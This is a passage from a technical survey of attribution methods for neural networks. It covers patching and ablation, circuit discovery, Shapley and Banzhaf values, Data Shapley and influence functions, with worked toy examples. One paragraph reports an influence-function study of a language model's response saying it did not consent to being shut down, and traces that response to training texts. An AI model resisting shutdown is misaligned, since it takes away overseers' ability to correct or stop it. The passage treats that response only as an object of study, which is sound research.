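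Patching can also go in either direction. Meng and colleagues put one clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This shows whether a component is sufficient. Noising puts one corrupted activation into a clean run, which shows whether the component is necessary.

Only noising matches the leave-one-out formula. Denoising is closer to adding one element to an empty set, *v*({*i*}) − *v*(∅), which *Explaining by Removing* treats as a separate way to summarise. This match is only approximate, because a restored component also carries clean information from earlier components. Zhang and colleagues put Meng and colleagues' method in the same row as occlusion and leave-one-out, although it measures the effect of restoring a component.

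### What replaces a component

Without a suitable second prompt, the experimenter has to choose a replacement value. Suppose a head outputs 9 for negative reviews and 11 for positive ones, in equal numbers, and a later layer subtracts 10 to get −1 or 1. Four common replacements do the following:

| Replacement for the head's output | Result after subtracting 10 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
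| Zero | always −10 | 101 |
| Mean | always 0 | 1 |
| Resampled from a random review | −1 or 1, unrelated to this review | 2 |
| Optimal constant (here also 10) | always 0 | 1 |

All four ablations delete the head's information about the review. Zero ablation also gives the later layer a value it never gets in normal use, and resampling gives it information about the wrong review. Li and Janson (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) call these side effects "spoofing" and argue that a component's importance should reflect only the deletion.

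One proposed replacement is the constant that keeps the altered model's outputs closest to the original ones on average. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, none of which beats the best one. In practice, the search for this constant starts from the mean and uses gradient descent. Some spoofing may remain, since later layers may not treat any value as "no information".

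Mean ablation requires choosing which inputs to average over. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". All their test sentences repeat one name, so averaging over them would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. They averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

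In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) summarise the problem as "Ablation is not removal". They set a component's weights to zero, whereas patching overwrites its activity. In both cases the component stays in the network and later layers receive altered values, so the word *removal* is less exact for components than for training data. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed that the choice of corruption can change the conclusions.

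### From components to connections

Patching a head changes everything that depends on it. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. Path patching replaces the head's output only along chosen connections, such as those that reach the final output without passing through another head.

They found three heads that directly favoured the correct name and two that worked against it. They then patched the connections into the three helpful heads to find out what those heads depended on, and repeated this step backwards through the model. The resulting circuit had 26 heads.

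*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) automated this kind of search with a method called ACDC, which represents the model as a graph of components and connections. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the activity on one connection at a time with activity from a corrupted input. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection and continues with the smaller graph. The connections left at the end form the circuit.

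Strictly speaking, ACDC selects connections rather than scoring them. It measures leave-one-out effects in the full model only until it deletes its first connection, because it tests each later connection with the deleted ones still removed.

### Why the scores don't add up

The leave-one-out scores for the toy function *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc* were 8, 6 and 6. They sum to 20, although the total to explain is only 8, because each of the three elements gets full credit for the 6 that they produce together.

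The opposite happens when elements can replace each other. Let *v* be 4 if *b* or *c* is present, and 0 if neither is. Removing either one alone leaves *v* at 4 because the other is still present, so both score 0, although together they are responsible for the whole output.

| Method | Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* when *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc* | Scores when *v* = 4 if *b* or *c* is present |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 8, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
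| Add one to nothing | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 4 |
| Average when present (as in RISE) | 3.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 4, 4 |

Adding one element at a time finds the redundant pair but misses *b* and *c* in the first function. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly point out that, in patching, noising finds all the parts of an AND circuit, where every part is necessary, and denoising finds all the parts of an OR circuit, where any one is enough. The RISE average gives some credit in both functions, but in the second it gives 3 to *a*, which does nothing. ACDC would keep either *b* or *c*, depending on which it tested first.

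Redundancy of this kind occurs with all three targets. If a review says "superb" twice and one "superb" is enough for a positive label, masking either one doesn't change the label. If a training set contains two copies of a review and one is deleted, the model can still learn the same thing from the other. Eshuijs and colleagues' planted reviews are a larger case of this, since dozens or hundreds of them can nearly substitute for one another.

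Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads that normally contribute little to the answer but take over when the researchers disable the main heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a main head that contributes 4 points would lower the output by only 1.2, and disabling only the backup would have almost no effect. Path patching from the main head straight to the output would still measure the full 4 points, because the change never reaches the backup.

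"All the others stay" means something different for each target. When we mask a word, the other words don't change. When we ablate a head, the other heads keep their weights, but the activity of later heads can change. When we delete a training review, the other reviews stay the same, but every weight in the model can change. A low leave-one-out score may mean that an element has little effect or that something else compensated for its absence, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

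One remedy is to remove groups of elements. Removing pairs finds the redundant pair in the toy function, but testing every pair of Eshuijs and colleagues' 24,862 training reviews would take about 309 million removals. Game-theoretic methods, such as the Shapley value, instead average an element's effect over groups of many sizes.

### What removal costs

Each removal of a feature or component usually takes one forward pass (one run of the trained model on one input), while each removal of training data takes a whole training run.

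| Removal | Example | Computation for all elements |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 64-pixel square moved in steps of 8 across a 224-pixel image | 441 forward passes |
| RISE masks | the same image | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes |
| One filter at a time | ResNet-18, a small image classifier | 2,306 forward passes |
| One training review at a time | the film-review classifier | 24,862 training runs |

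If each training run took ten minutes, the last row would take almost six months on one machine, and averaging over ten seeds would take ten times as long. However, the same retrained models can score any number of test reviews, whereas masking and ablation must be repeated for each new input.

Some choices of removal also take more compute than a single pass. A marginal or conditional average needs many passes for each feature, and optimal ablation needs a short optimisation for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, allows up to 1,000 steps per component. Testing connections takes more compute than testing components because there are so many connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts about 81,000 in Pythia-410m, a fairly small language model.

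## Theorems on game-theoretic scores

Leave-one-out measures an element's effect in one context, while the Shapley value averages it over every context. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a cooperative game, which in attribution are *v*, among the players. If there are *d* elements, the score of element *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

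where the sum runs over every subset *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of *i* to *S*. The first is the probability that exactly the elements of *S* come before *i* when all the elements join in random order.

The formula in Zhang and colleagues' appendix lacks a factor of 1/*d*. For the toy function *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc*, it would give 12, 6 and 6, which add up to three times the output of 8. The correct weights are these:

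| Others already present | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight | *a* adds | *b* adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| one (two such subsets) | 1/6 each | 1/4 each | 2 | 0 |
| both | 1/3 | 1/4 | 8 | 6 |

The Shapley value of *a* is therefore 2/3 + 2/6 + 2/6 + 8/3 = 4, and the values of *b* and *c* are both 6/3 = 2.

The Banzhaf value weights every subset by 1/2^(*d*−1), which gives 14/4 = 3.5 for *a* and 6/4 = 1.5 for *b* and *c*. According to *The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2025), Penrose introduced it in 1946, and Banzhaf later reintroduced it, to measure a voter's power when some voters have more votes than others. When there are many elements, most subsets contain about half of them, so the Banzhaf value mostly describes an element's effect when about half of the others are present. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every subset size.

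### What the axioms require

Shapley proved that only one scoring rule satisfies four axioms for every possible *v*. Each axiom means something slightly different for each target:

| Axiom | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null element: an element that never changes *v* scores 0 | a word that makes no difference in any masked version of the review | a review that makes no difference to any training set | a neuron whose weights are all zero |
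| Symmetry: interchangeable elements score the same | two words with the same effect in every context | two copies of a review | two heads that can stand in for each other everywhere |
| Additivity: scores for *v* + *w* are the scores for *v* plus those for *w* | adding two classifiers' outputs adds their word scores | scores for a test set are the sum of scores for its items | hospitals can score neurons on private test data and add the results |
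| Efficiency: scores sum to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅) | output on the review minus output on a blank one | trained model's performance minus that of a constant guess | accuracy of the intact network minus accuracy with everything ablated |

The neuron and hospital examples come from Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*.

The proof uses the fact that any *v* that is 0 for the empty group is a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 when all members of a particular group are present and 0 otherwise. For each weighted function, outsiders score 0 by the null axiom, members score equally by symmetry, and efficiency fixes the total. By additivity, the scores for *v* are the sums of these scores. The toy function is 2 times the simple function for {*a*} plus 6 times the one for {*a*, *b*, *c*}, so *a* scores 2 + 6/3 = 4.

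The Banzhaf value satisfies every axiom except efficiency. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) states that, for these simple functions, the Banzhaf value gives each member of a group of *m* a score of 1/2^(*m*−1). In the toy function, each element gets a quarter of the 6 instead of a third, so the scores sum to 6.5 instead of 8.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) introduced Data Shapley in *What is your data worth?* They listed only the first three axioms and stated that these lead to the Shapley formula, up to a constant factor. But the Banzhaf value also satisfies all three, as does leave-one-out, which Ghorbani and Zou had rejected for failing them. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, set out the general result, which Dubey and colleagues proved in 1981. Apart from a convention about scale, the rules that satisfy the first three axioms are the semivalues, weighted averages of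 marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the size of *S*. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency, so the claim that it is uniquely fair depends on that axiom.

For the redundant pair, where *v* is 4 if *b* or *c* is present, both values give *b* and *c* a score of 2 each. This is an improvement on leave-one-out, which gave them 0. The two values always agree when only two elements matter, and here *a* has no effect.

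Shapley and Banzhaf values differ when there are more substitutes. Suppose any one of 75 planted film reviews were enough to teach a classifier a shortcut worth 4 points. Each review would have a Shapley value of about 0.05. Its Banzhaf value would be 4/2⁷⁴, effectively zero, because a random half of the training set almost certainly contains another planted review.

### Owen's multilinear extension

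Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended *v* from subsets to probabilities. Let each element *j* be present with probability *x*ⱼ, independently of the others. Then the expected value of *v* is

*F*(*x*) = Σ_*S* *v*(*S*) Π_{*j* in *S*} *x*ⱼ Π_{*j* not in *S*} (1 − *x*ⱼ).

*F* is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, and equals *v* when every probability is 0 or 1. Its derivative with respect to *x*ᵢ is the expected marginal contribution of *i*. Different scores come from taking that derivative at different points:

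| Where to take the derivative | Score | *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc* | Redundant pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| all probabilities 0 | add one to nothing | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 4 |
| all probabilities ½ | Banzhaf value | 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 2, 2 |
| average along the diagonal | Shapley value | 4, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |
| all probabilities 1 | leave-one-out | 8, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |

On the diagonal, every probability equals the same number *t*, which ranges from 0 to 1. *Multilinear Extensions and the Banzhaf Value* (Owen, 1975) added the midpoint result.

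For the toy function, *F* is again 2*a* + 6*abc*, where the letters now stand for probabilities. Its derivatives are 2 + 6*bc*, 6*ac* and 6*ab*, which become 2 + 6*t*², 6*t*² and 6*t*² on the diagonal. Setting *t* to 1 gives 8, 6 and 6, and setting it to ½ gives 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The average of 6*t*² between 0 and 1 is 2, so the Shapley values are 4, 2 and 2. For the redundant pair, *F* = 4(*b* + *c* − *bc*), and the derivative for *b* falls linearly from 4 to 0 along the diagonal, so its value at *t* = ½ equals its average, 2.

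The general proof needs one integral. On the diagonal, the probability that exactly the elements of *S* are present, among those other than *i*, is *t*^|*S*| (1 − *t*)^(*d*−|*S*|−1). Integrating this over *t* from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley weight, |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!. Efficiency also follows, because moving along the diagonal takes *F* from *v*(∅) to *v*(*N*), and the elements' contributions along the way add up to the total change. Integrated Gradients uses the same argument, but on a line through the network's inputs.

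*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes every semivalue as an average of the diagonal derivative under some probability distribution over *t*. Choosing a semivalue therefore means choosing how full the context should be. This applies equally to words, reviews and heads, and is the strongest mathematical link so far between the three columns of Zhang and colleagues' table. It also places leave-one-out and the Shapley value, which the table lists in separate rows, in one family.

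Interaction indices use higher derivatives of *F*. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains, the Shapley interaction index of a pair averages the second derivative along the diagonal, and the Banzhaf interaction index averages it over all combinations of probabilities. Both indices are 3 for each pair in the toy function and −4 for the redundant pair. A positive index means that two elements do more together than separately, and a negative one means that they can replace each other. The Shapley value of *b* is 2 in both functions, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. The Fourier representation that Butler and colleagues fit with ProxySPEX is enough to calculate all these scores.

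### Making the average affordable

Computing an exact Shapley value requires *v* for all 2^*d* subsets. The usual way to estimate it is to add the elements one at a time in a random order, record each change in *v*, and average each element's changes over many orders. For words, KernelSHAP, the usual form of SHAP, can estimate the values with a linear fit instead. For training data, a single order takes as many training runs as scoring the whole dataset by leave-one-out.

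Ghorbani and Zou's truncated method for Data Shapley stops adding examples in each order once the model performs almost as well as one trained on all the data. The remaining examples score zero for that order. Zhang and colleagues write that this method uses gradients, but the published algorithm uses only changes in performance.

Ghorbani and Zou used Data Shapley to value patient data from 22 UK health centres for predicting colon cancer. The data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients didn't differ significantly, which may explain the negative value.

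A year later they adapted the method to neurons and changed which steps it skips. The data version skips the last additions in each random order, because a model trained on most of the data is already nearly as good as it will get. The neuron version skips the steps where most filters are ablated, because the network doesn't work at all there and adding one filter changes nothing. It starts from the intact network, ablates filters in random order, and stops when performance falls below a threshold.

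The neuron version also uses a multi-armed bandit, a method for deciding which uncertain options to sample next. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score and continues sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. In a face classifier with 2,976 filters, this cut the samples needed for most filters from about 100,000 to under 10,000, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.988 with the slower one. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, ablating the top 20 lowered accuracy from 74% to 8%, while ablating 20 random filters had no effect.

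The bandit saves computation whenever only the largest scores matter. It uses nothing specific to neurons, so it should also work for words or training examples. Two other shortcuts require the target to be training data.

Jia and colleagues' nearest-neighbour shortcut replaces the network with a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar training examples. Suppose it copies only the nearest one, and that three training reviews, from nearest to furthest, have the right, wrong and right label for a test review. If a correct prediction is worth 1, and a wrong prediction or an empty training set is worth 0, the reviews' Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. Even the furthest review gets credit, since it decides the label when the others are absent. The scores depend only on the order and the labels, so computing them requires no training. But they describe the nearest-neighbour classifier,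 and the network may use the data differently.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, treat each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and *v*(*S*) is the drop in loss on a chosen validation example if only the examples in *S* update the weights. For a small step, this drop is approximately a sum with one term per example, so the Shapley value of example *z* is just its own term:

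*η* × (validation gradient · gradient of *z*),

where *η* is the learning rate. Additivity allows these scores to be summed over all steps. The total is identical to the idealised version of TracIn, which Zhang and colleagues list as a gradient method. A perturbation score and a gradient score are therefore the same here, to first order.

Duplicates share credit only in the second-order version, which subtracts (*η*²/2) *g*ᵀ*HG*, where *g* is the gradient of *z*, *H* is the Hessian of the validation loss and *G* is the sum of the batch's gradients. Typical errors in a step's effect were below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for the second-order one. The first-order scores added almost nothing to training time, because a single backward pass yields all the dot products. The second-order scores roughly doubled training time.

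Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores. When the researchers removed these texts and retrained the model, it reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

However, in-run scores differ from Data Shapley in that they explain one particular training run, which is an advantage for someone auditing a finished model. The method scores each step starting from the weights that training had reached, so an early example gets no credit for changing what the model learned from later ones. The method requires the validation examples before training starts, unless someone saves intermediate versions of the model.

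### Scores when retraining is noisy

Wang and Jia scored 20 images from CIFAR-10 in five runs with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. Five of the images had wrong labels, and their scores overlapped heavily with those of the other 15.

Training on each subset many times and averaging the results would fix this, but it would take a lot of compute. Wang and Jia instead look for the semivalue whose ranking best withstands errors in *v*. They define a semivalue's safety margin as the smallest total error in the values of *v* that could reverse the order of two clearly different examples, and prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue.

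The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. Like a RISE score, it comes from simple averages of *v*, so each trained model contributes to every example's score. In the toy function, the Banzhaf value of *b* is the average of *v* with *b* present minus the average with *b* absent, 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

The theorem covers the worst possible error, which may be very different from the noise that training produces. Wang and Jia defend this choice on the grounds that the actual noise is hard to analyse even for a one-variable linear regression. A more serious restriction is that "clearly different" means different by at least a fixed amount at every subset size. Examples with many substitutes, like the planted reviews, matter mostly in small subsets, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

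*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) starts instead from the observation that adding one example to a large set changes performance very little. With 200 training examples, 10% mislabelled, the contributions of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples overlapped once the subsets were larger than about 150. The method therefore gives small subsets more weight. In Owen's terms, it averages the diagonal derivative using a Beta distribution over *t*. The Beta(4, 1) version has density 4(1 − *t*)³, which is highest near the empty set. Its scores are 2.4, 0.4 and 0.4 for the toy function and 0, 3.2 and 3.2 for the redundant pair. This version gives high scores to elements that can replace each other and little credit to elements that need partners.

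The two remedies give most weight to different contexts, half-full sets for the Banzhaf value and small sets for Beta Shapley. Wang and Jia report that the Banzhaf value did better than Beta Shapley at finding bad data when training was random. Neither argument applies directly to components, because mean-ablating a filter in a fixed network gives the same result each time on the same images. The lack of a Banzhaf method for components in Zhang and colleagues' table may therefore be less of a research opportunity than it looks.

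### Does efficiency matter when nothing is divided?

Efficiency is clearly useful for dividing money, since payments for three datasets should add up to the budget. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) notes that the other semivalues are of limited use for sharing costs, but that efficiency can be dropped when only measuring players' power. Most attribution is closer to measuring power, since model components such as attention heads are not paid.

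Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential in machine learning, because performance is often not money and doubling every Shapley value would leave the ranking unchanged. This is true, but the alternatives are not rescaled Shapley values, and they can change the ranking. For *v* = 1.8*a* + 6*bce*, the Shapley value ranks *b* (2) above *a* (1.8), while the Banzhaf value ranks *a* (1.8) above *b* (1.5).

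Kwon and Zou also prove that two semivalues with the same total for every *v* must be identical. Anyone who gives up efficiency therefore needs another reason to prefer one weighting. For training data, that reason can be noise, but for words and heads it must come from the question being asked. For example, leave-one-out is the right semivalue for predicting the effect of deleting one head from a working model, even if it is unfair.

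Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) also challenge additivity in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They cite a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without it, a rule could give nothing to null elements and split the total equally among the rest. Each of the toy elements would then get 8/3, although *a* contributes 2 by itself. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for useful scores in a linear model, but doubt that it helps elsewhere. Additivity is easier to defend for training data, because the loss on a test set is a sum over test items.

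Kumar and colleagues' main example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If the values are 10, 1 and 0.5, the output is 5 and every feature scores 5/3, regardless of its size. They consider this equal split uninformative. But replacing any of the three values with its average makes the output zero, so equal credit seems right for measuring the effect of removing a feature, though it would be wrong for identifying which feature has an unusual value.

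Their objection about duplicates is harder to answer. Suppose a model outputs 6 when features *A* and *B* are both known, and 0 otherwise. Each feature scores 3. Now add a feature *C* that always equals *B*, so that knowing *A* and either *B* or *C* is enough. *A*'s score rises to 4, and *B* and *C* score 1 each, although the predictions are the same for all real data. An auditor's finding about *A* would therefore depend on whether somebody left a redundant column in the table. The same problem affects payment for training data. If the owner of *b* in the redundant pair adds a copy, the three substitutes score 4/3 each, and the owner's share rises from 2 to 2⅔.

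One reply, from Frye and colleagues, is to drop symmetry and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If *B* causes its copy *C*, then *C* gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the analyst already knows about the causes.

Other critiques compare Shapley values with logical rules. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in no minimal rule that guarantees the prediction, and shows that such features can have non-zero scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

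A feature can have a nonzero Shapley value even when it is irrelevant to what guarantees the output. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and each word appears independently in half of reviews. For a review that contains only "superb", that word guarantees the output, so the absence of "moving" is irrelevant. But the absence of "moving" has a Shapley value of −1/8, because learning only that it is absent lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. The score is correct about expectations, but it misleads a reader who takes it to describe what guarantees the label.

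Readers may also take scores as advice on how to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues give a one-feature model, 2 − (*x* − 1)², with an average output of 0. At *x* = 1, the output and the feature's Shapley value are both 2, but raising *x* lowers the output. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Shapley framework is unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more mildly that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and that authors should report that choice. This is a fair answer for researchers, but it doesn't help a user who sees only the score.

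Giving up efficiency also recovers only a small part of the information in *v*. With ten elements and *v*(∅) = 0, *v* has 1,023 free values. According to *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026), all the semivalues, which satisfy symmetry but need not satisfy efficiency, together determine only 91 independent quantities. Weighted Shapley values keep efficiency but treat elements unequally, and together they determine all 1,023. The loss of information therefore comes from symmetry.

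## Gradient methods derived as approximations to removal

Gradient methods estimate the effect of removing an element without removing it. They rely on the first-order Taylor expansion, which extends a function in a straight line from a known point:

*F*(*u* + *δ*) ≈ *F*(*u*) + *F*′(*u*) × *δ*.

In attribution, *u* is a number that sets how present an element is, and *δ* is the change that removes or restores it. The estimate is accurate if *δ* is small or *F* is nearly straight. There is one basic method of this kind for each target, and each takes a different derivative:

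| Target | Method | Derivative of the output with respect to | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | gradient × input | the feature's value | value minus baseline |
| Components | attribution patching | the component's activation | clean activation minus corrupted activation |
| Training examples | influence function | the example's importance weight | 1, because removal lowers this weight from 1 to 0 |

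An importance weight multiplies one example's loss during training, so it is separate from the network's own weights. Zhang and colleagues describe data methods by the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The influence function also uses that derivative, but as a step towards computing the derivative in the table.

### Gradient × input

With a baseline of zero, the score of feature *i* is *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate this score by analogy with linear models, where a feature's usual score is its coefficient times its value. They treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a network. The network represents a word by hundreds of numbers, so a word's score is the sum of *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ over those numbers.

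For the toy function *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc*, gradient × input at the full input gives the leave-one-out scores of 8, 6 and 6 for *a*, *b* and *c*. The gradient at zero gives the scores for adding each element alone to an empty input, which are 2, 0 and 0.

Deng and colleagues describe gradient × input as crediting a feature with only its own first-order effect and no joint effects. That description fits the derivatives at zero but not those at the full input, where each element gets the full 6 that the three produce together.

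### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every activation it tests. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces all of these with two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the bag, and save every activation again.
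3. From the corrupted run, compute the gradient of the output measure with respect to every activation. Here the measure is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John".

A component's score is (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient, summed over the entries of the activation. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to activations only as an intermediate result, but this method keeps it to calculate the score.

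GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, which makes attribution patching roughly 30,000 times faster.

Attribution patching estimates denoising when the gradient comes from the corrupted run, and noising when it comes from the clean run. In the toy function, the scores are 2, 0, 0 in the first case and 8, 6, 6 in the second, so researchers should report which run supplied the gradient along with the scores. The scores of heads in one layer add up to the estimate for the whole layer, but scores from different layers can't be added this way because later activations depend on earlier ones.

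In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy extend the method to connections (edges). Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input, again for all connections at once, and then prunes the lowest-scoring ones. ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests connections. Edge attribution patching doesn't have this problem, but if two connections can replace each other and the gradients come from the clean run, both score 0 and the pruning may delete both.

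Nanda recommends attribution patching for finding candidate components, which real patching can then check. Missed components are therefore worse than false alarms. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that cause misses.

### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives the standard derivation. The network weights θ̂ minimise the average training loss, *R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ). Adding a small extra importance *ε* to one review *z* gives new weights θ̂(*ε*), which minimise *R*(θ) + *εL*(*z*, θ).

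1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇*R*(θ̂(*ε*)) + *ε*∇*L*(*z*, θ̂(*ε*)) = 0.
2. Let Δ = θ̂(*ε*) − θ̂ and expand around θ̂, where ∇*R* is zero. To first order in *ε*, this leaves *H*Δ + *ε*∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0, where *H* is the Hessian of *R*.
3. Solving for the change gives Δ ≈ −*ε* *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
4. Removing *z* means setting *ε* to −1/*n*. Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the test loss gives the predicted change in that loss:

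(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*_test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

A positive result means that the test loss would rise without *z*, so *z* was helpful.

For example, suppose a model gives every film the same rating and learns that rating by minimising half the squared error on three training ratings, 1, 2 and 6. It learns their average, 3. Here *H* = 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will change the model's rating by (3 − 6)/3 = −1. The actual change is −1.5, since the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. If *w* is the importance weight of the 6, the model's rating is (3 + 6*w*)/(2 + *w*). The influence function underestimates the change because it uses only the slope at *w* = 1, which is 1, while the slope rises to 2.25 as *w* falls to 0.

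With *n* ratings, the predicted change is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so with 24,862 ratings the error would be negligible. The straight-line approximation is therefore better justified for removing one review from a large training set than for removing one word from a short review, where the removal may be a drastic change.

The Hessian accounts for how much a change in the weights would raise the loss on the other training examples. Dropping *H*⁻¹ leaves the dot product of two gradients, which is GradDot. Koh and Liang show that, for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, many training images with the same label as the test image are harmful. Without *H*⁻¹, every training image with that label appears helpful and every other image appears harmful, because pixel values are never negative.

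Step 1 requires that training has reached a minimum, and step 3 requires an invertible *H*. If the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, there is only one minimum and *H* is invertible there. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. They have many equally good solutions, developers often stop training early, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant *λ* to the diagonal of *H*.

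Damping makes the influence-function formula favour solutions near the current weights, so it estimates a different quantity. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the formula then approximates a response that stays close to the trained network, and it matches the results of retraining poorly. *MAGIC* avoids the inverse Hessian by differentiating through the whole training run.

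### EK-FAC and other ways to handle the Hessian

GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, so its Hessian has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full Hessian by using only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Repeating this multiplication many times approximates *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*_test). The result doesn't depend on the training example, so they compute it once per test example and take its dot product with each training gradient.

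EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easier to invert. It ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has a Hessian block of about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 10 million. *Usable XAI* (2024) describes the remaining steps, which are to multiply the test gradient by the damped inverse for each layer, take the dot product with a training example's gradient, and sum over the layers.

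*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC approximated the damped response about as accurately as the older iterative method and was much faster. One test measured the influence of training texts on a response in which an AI assistant said it did not consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave its computer, Hal, behind. The study covered only some of the layers and searched only part of the training data, so it may have missed more influential texts.

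Zhang and colleagues list both influence functions and Integrated Hessians as second-order methods, but the two use second derivatives for different purposes. The influence function is a first derivative of the output with respect to an importance weight, and it uses an inverse Hessian only to calculate how the optimal network weights change with that importance weight. Integrated Hessians measures interactions between input features, so it takes second derivatives of the output with respect to pairs of features. It doesn't invert a Hessian, so a faster inversion method would not help it.

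### Saturation and SmoothGrad

Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature network that shows how a gradient can miss an effect:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*).

The function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 to 1 as *x* rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the function is saturated, meaning that it has gone flat. The gradient there is zero because small changes in *x* have no effect, yet returning *x* to 0 would lower the output by 1.

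Zhang and colleagues write that gradient × input mitigates saturation. Multiplying by a large input can enlarge a small gradient, but here the gradient is zero, so the product is 2 × 0 = 0.

A zero gradient can also match the effect of a single removal. For the redundant pair, where *v* is 4 if *b* or *c* is present, the gradient and the leave-one-out scores are all zero when both are present. Only removing both would reveal their effect, whereas in the ReLU example a single removal would reveal the effect that the gradient missed.

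Saturation also affects component and data attribution. An attention head that already gives 99.9% of its attention to one word hardly responds to small changes in its inputs. A training review that the trained classifier fits almost perfectly has a loss gradient near zero, so GradDot at the final weights gives it a score near zero, however much it influenced the classifier earlier in training.

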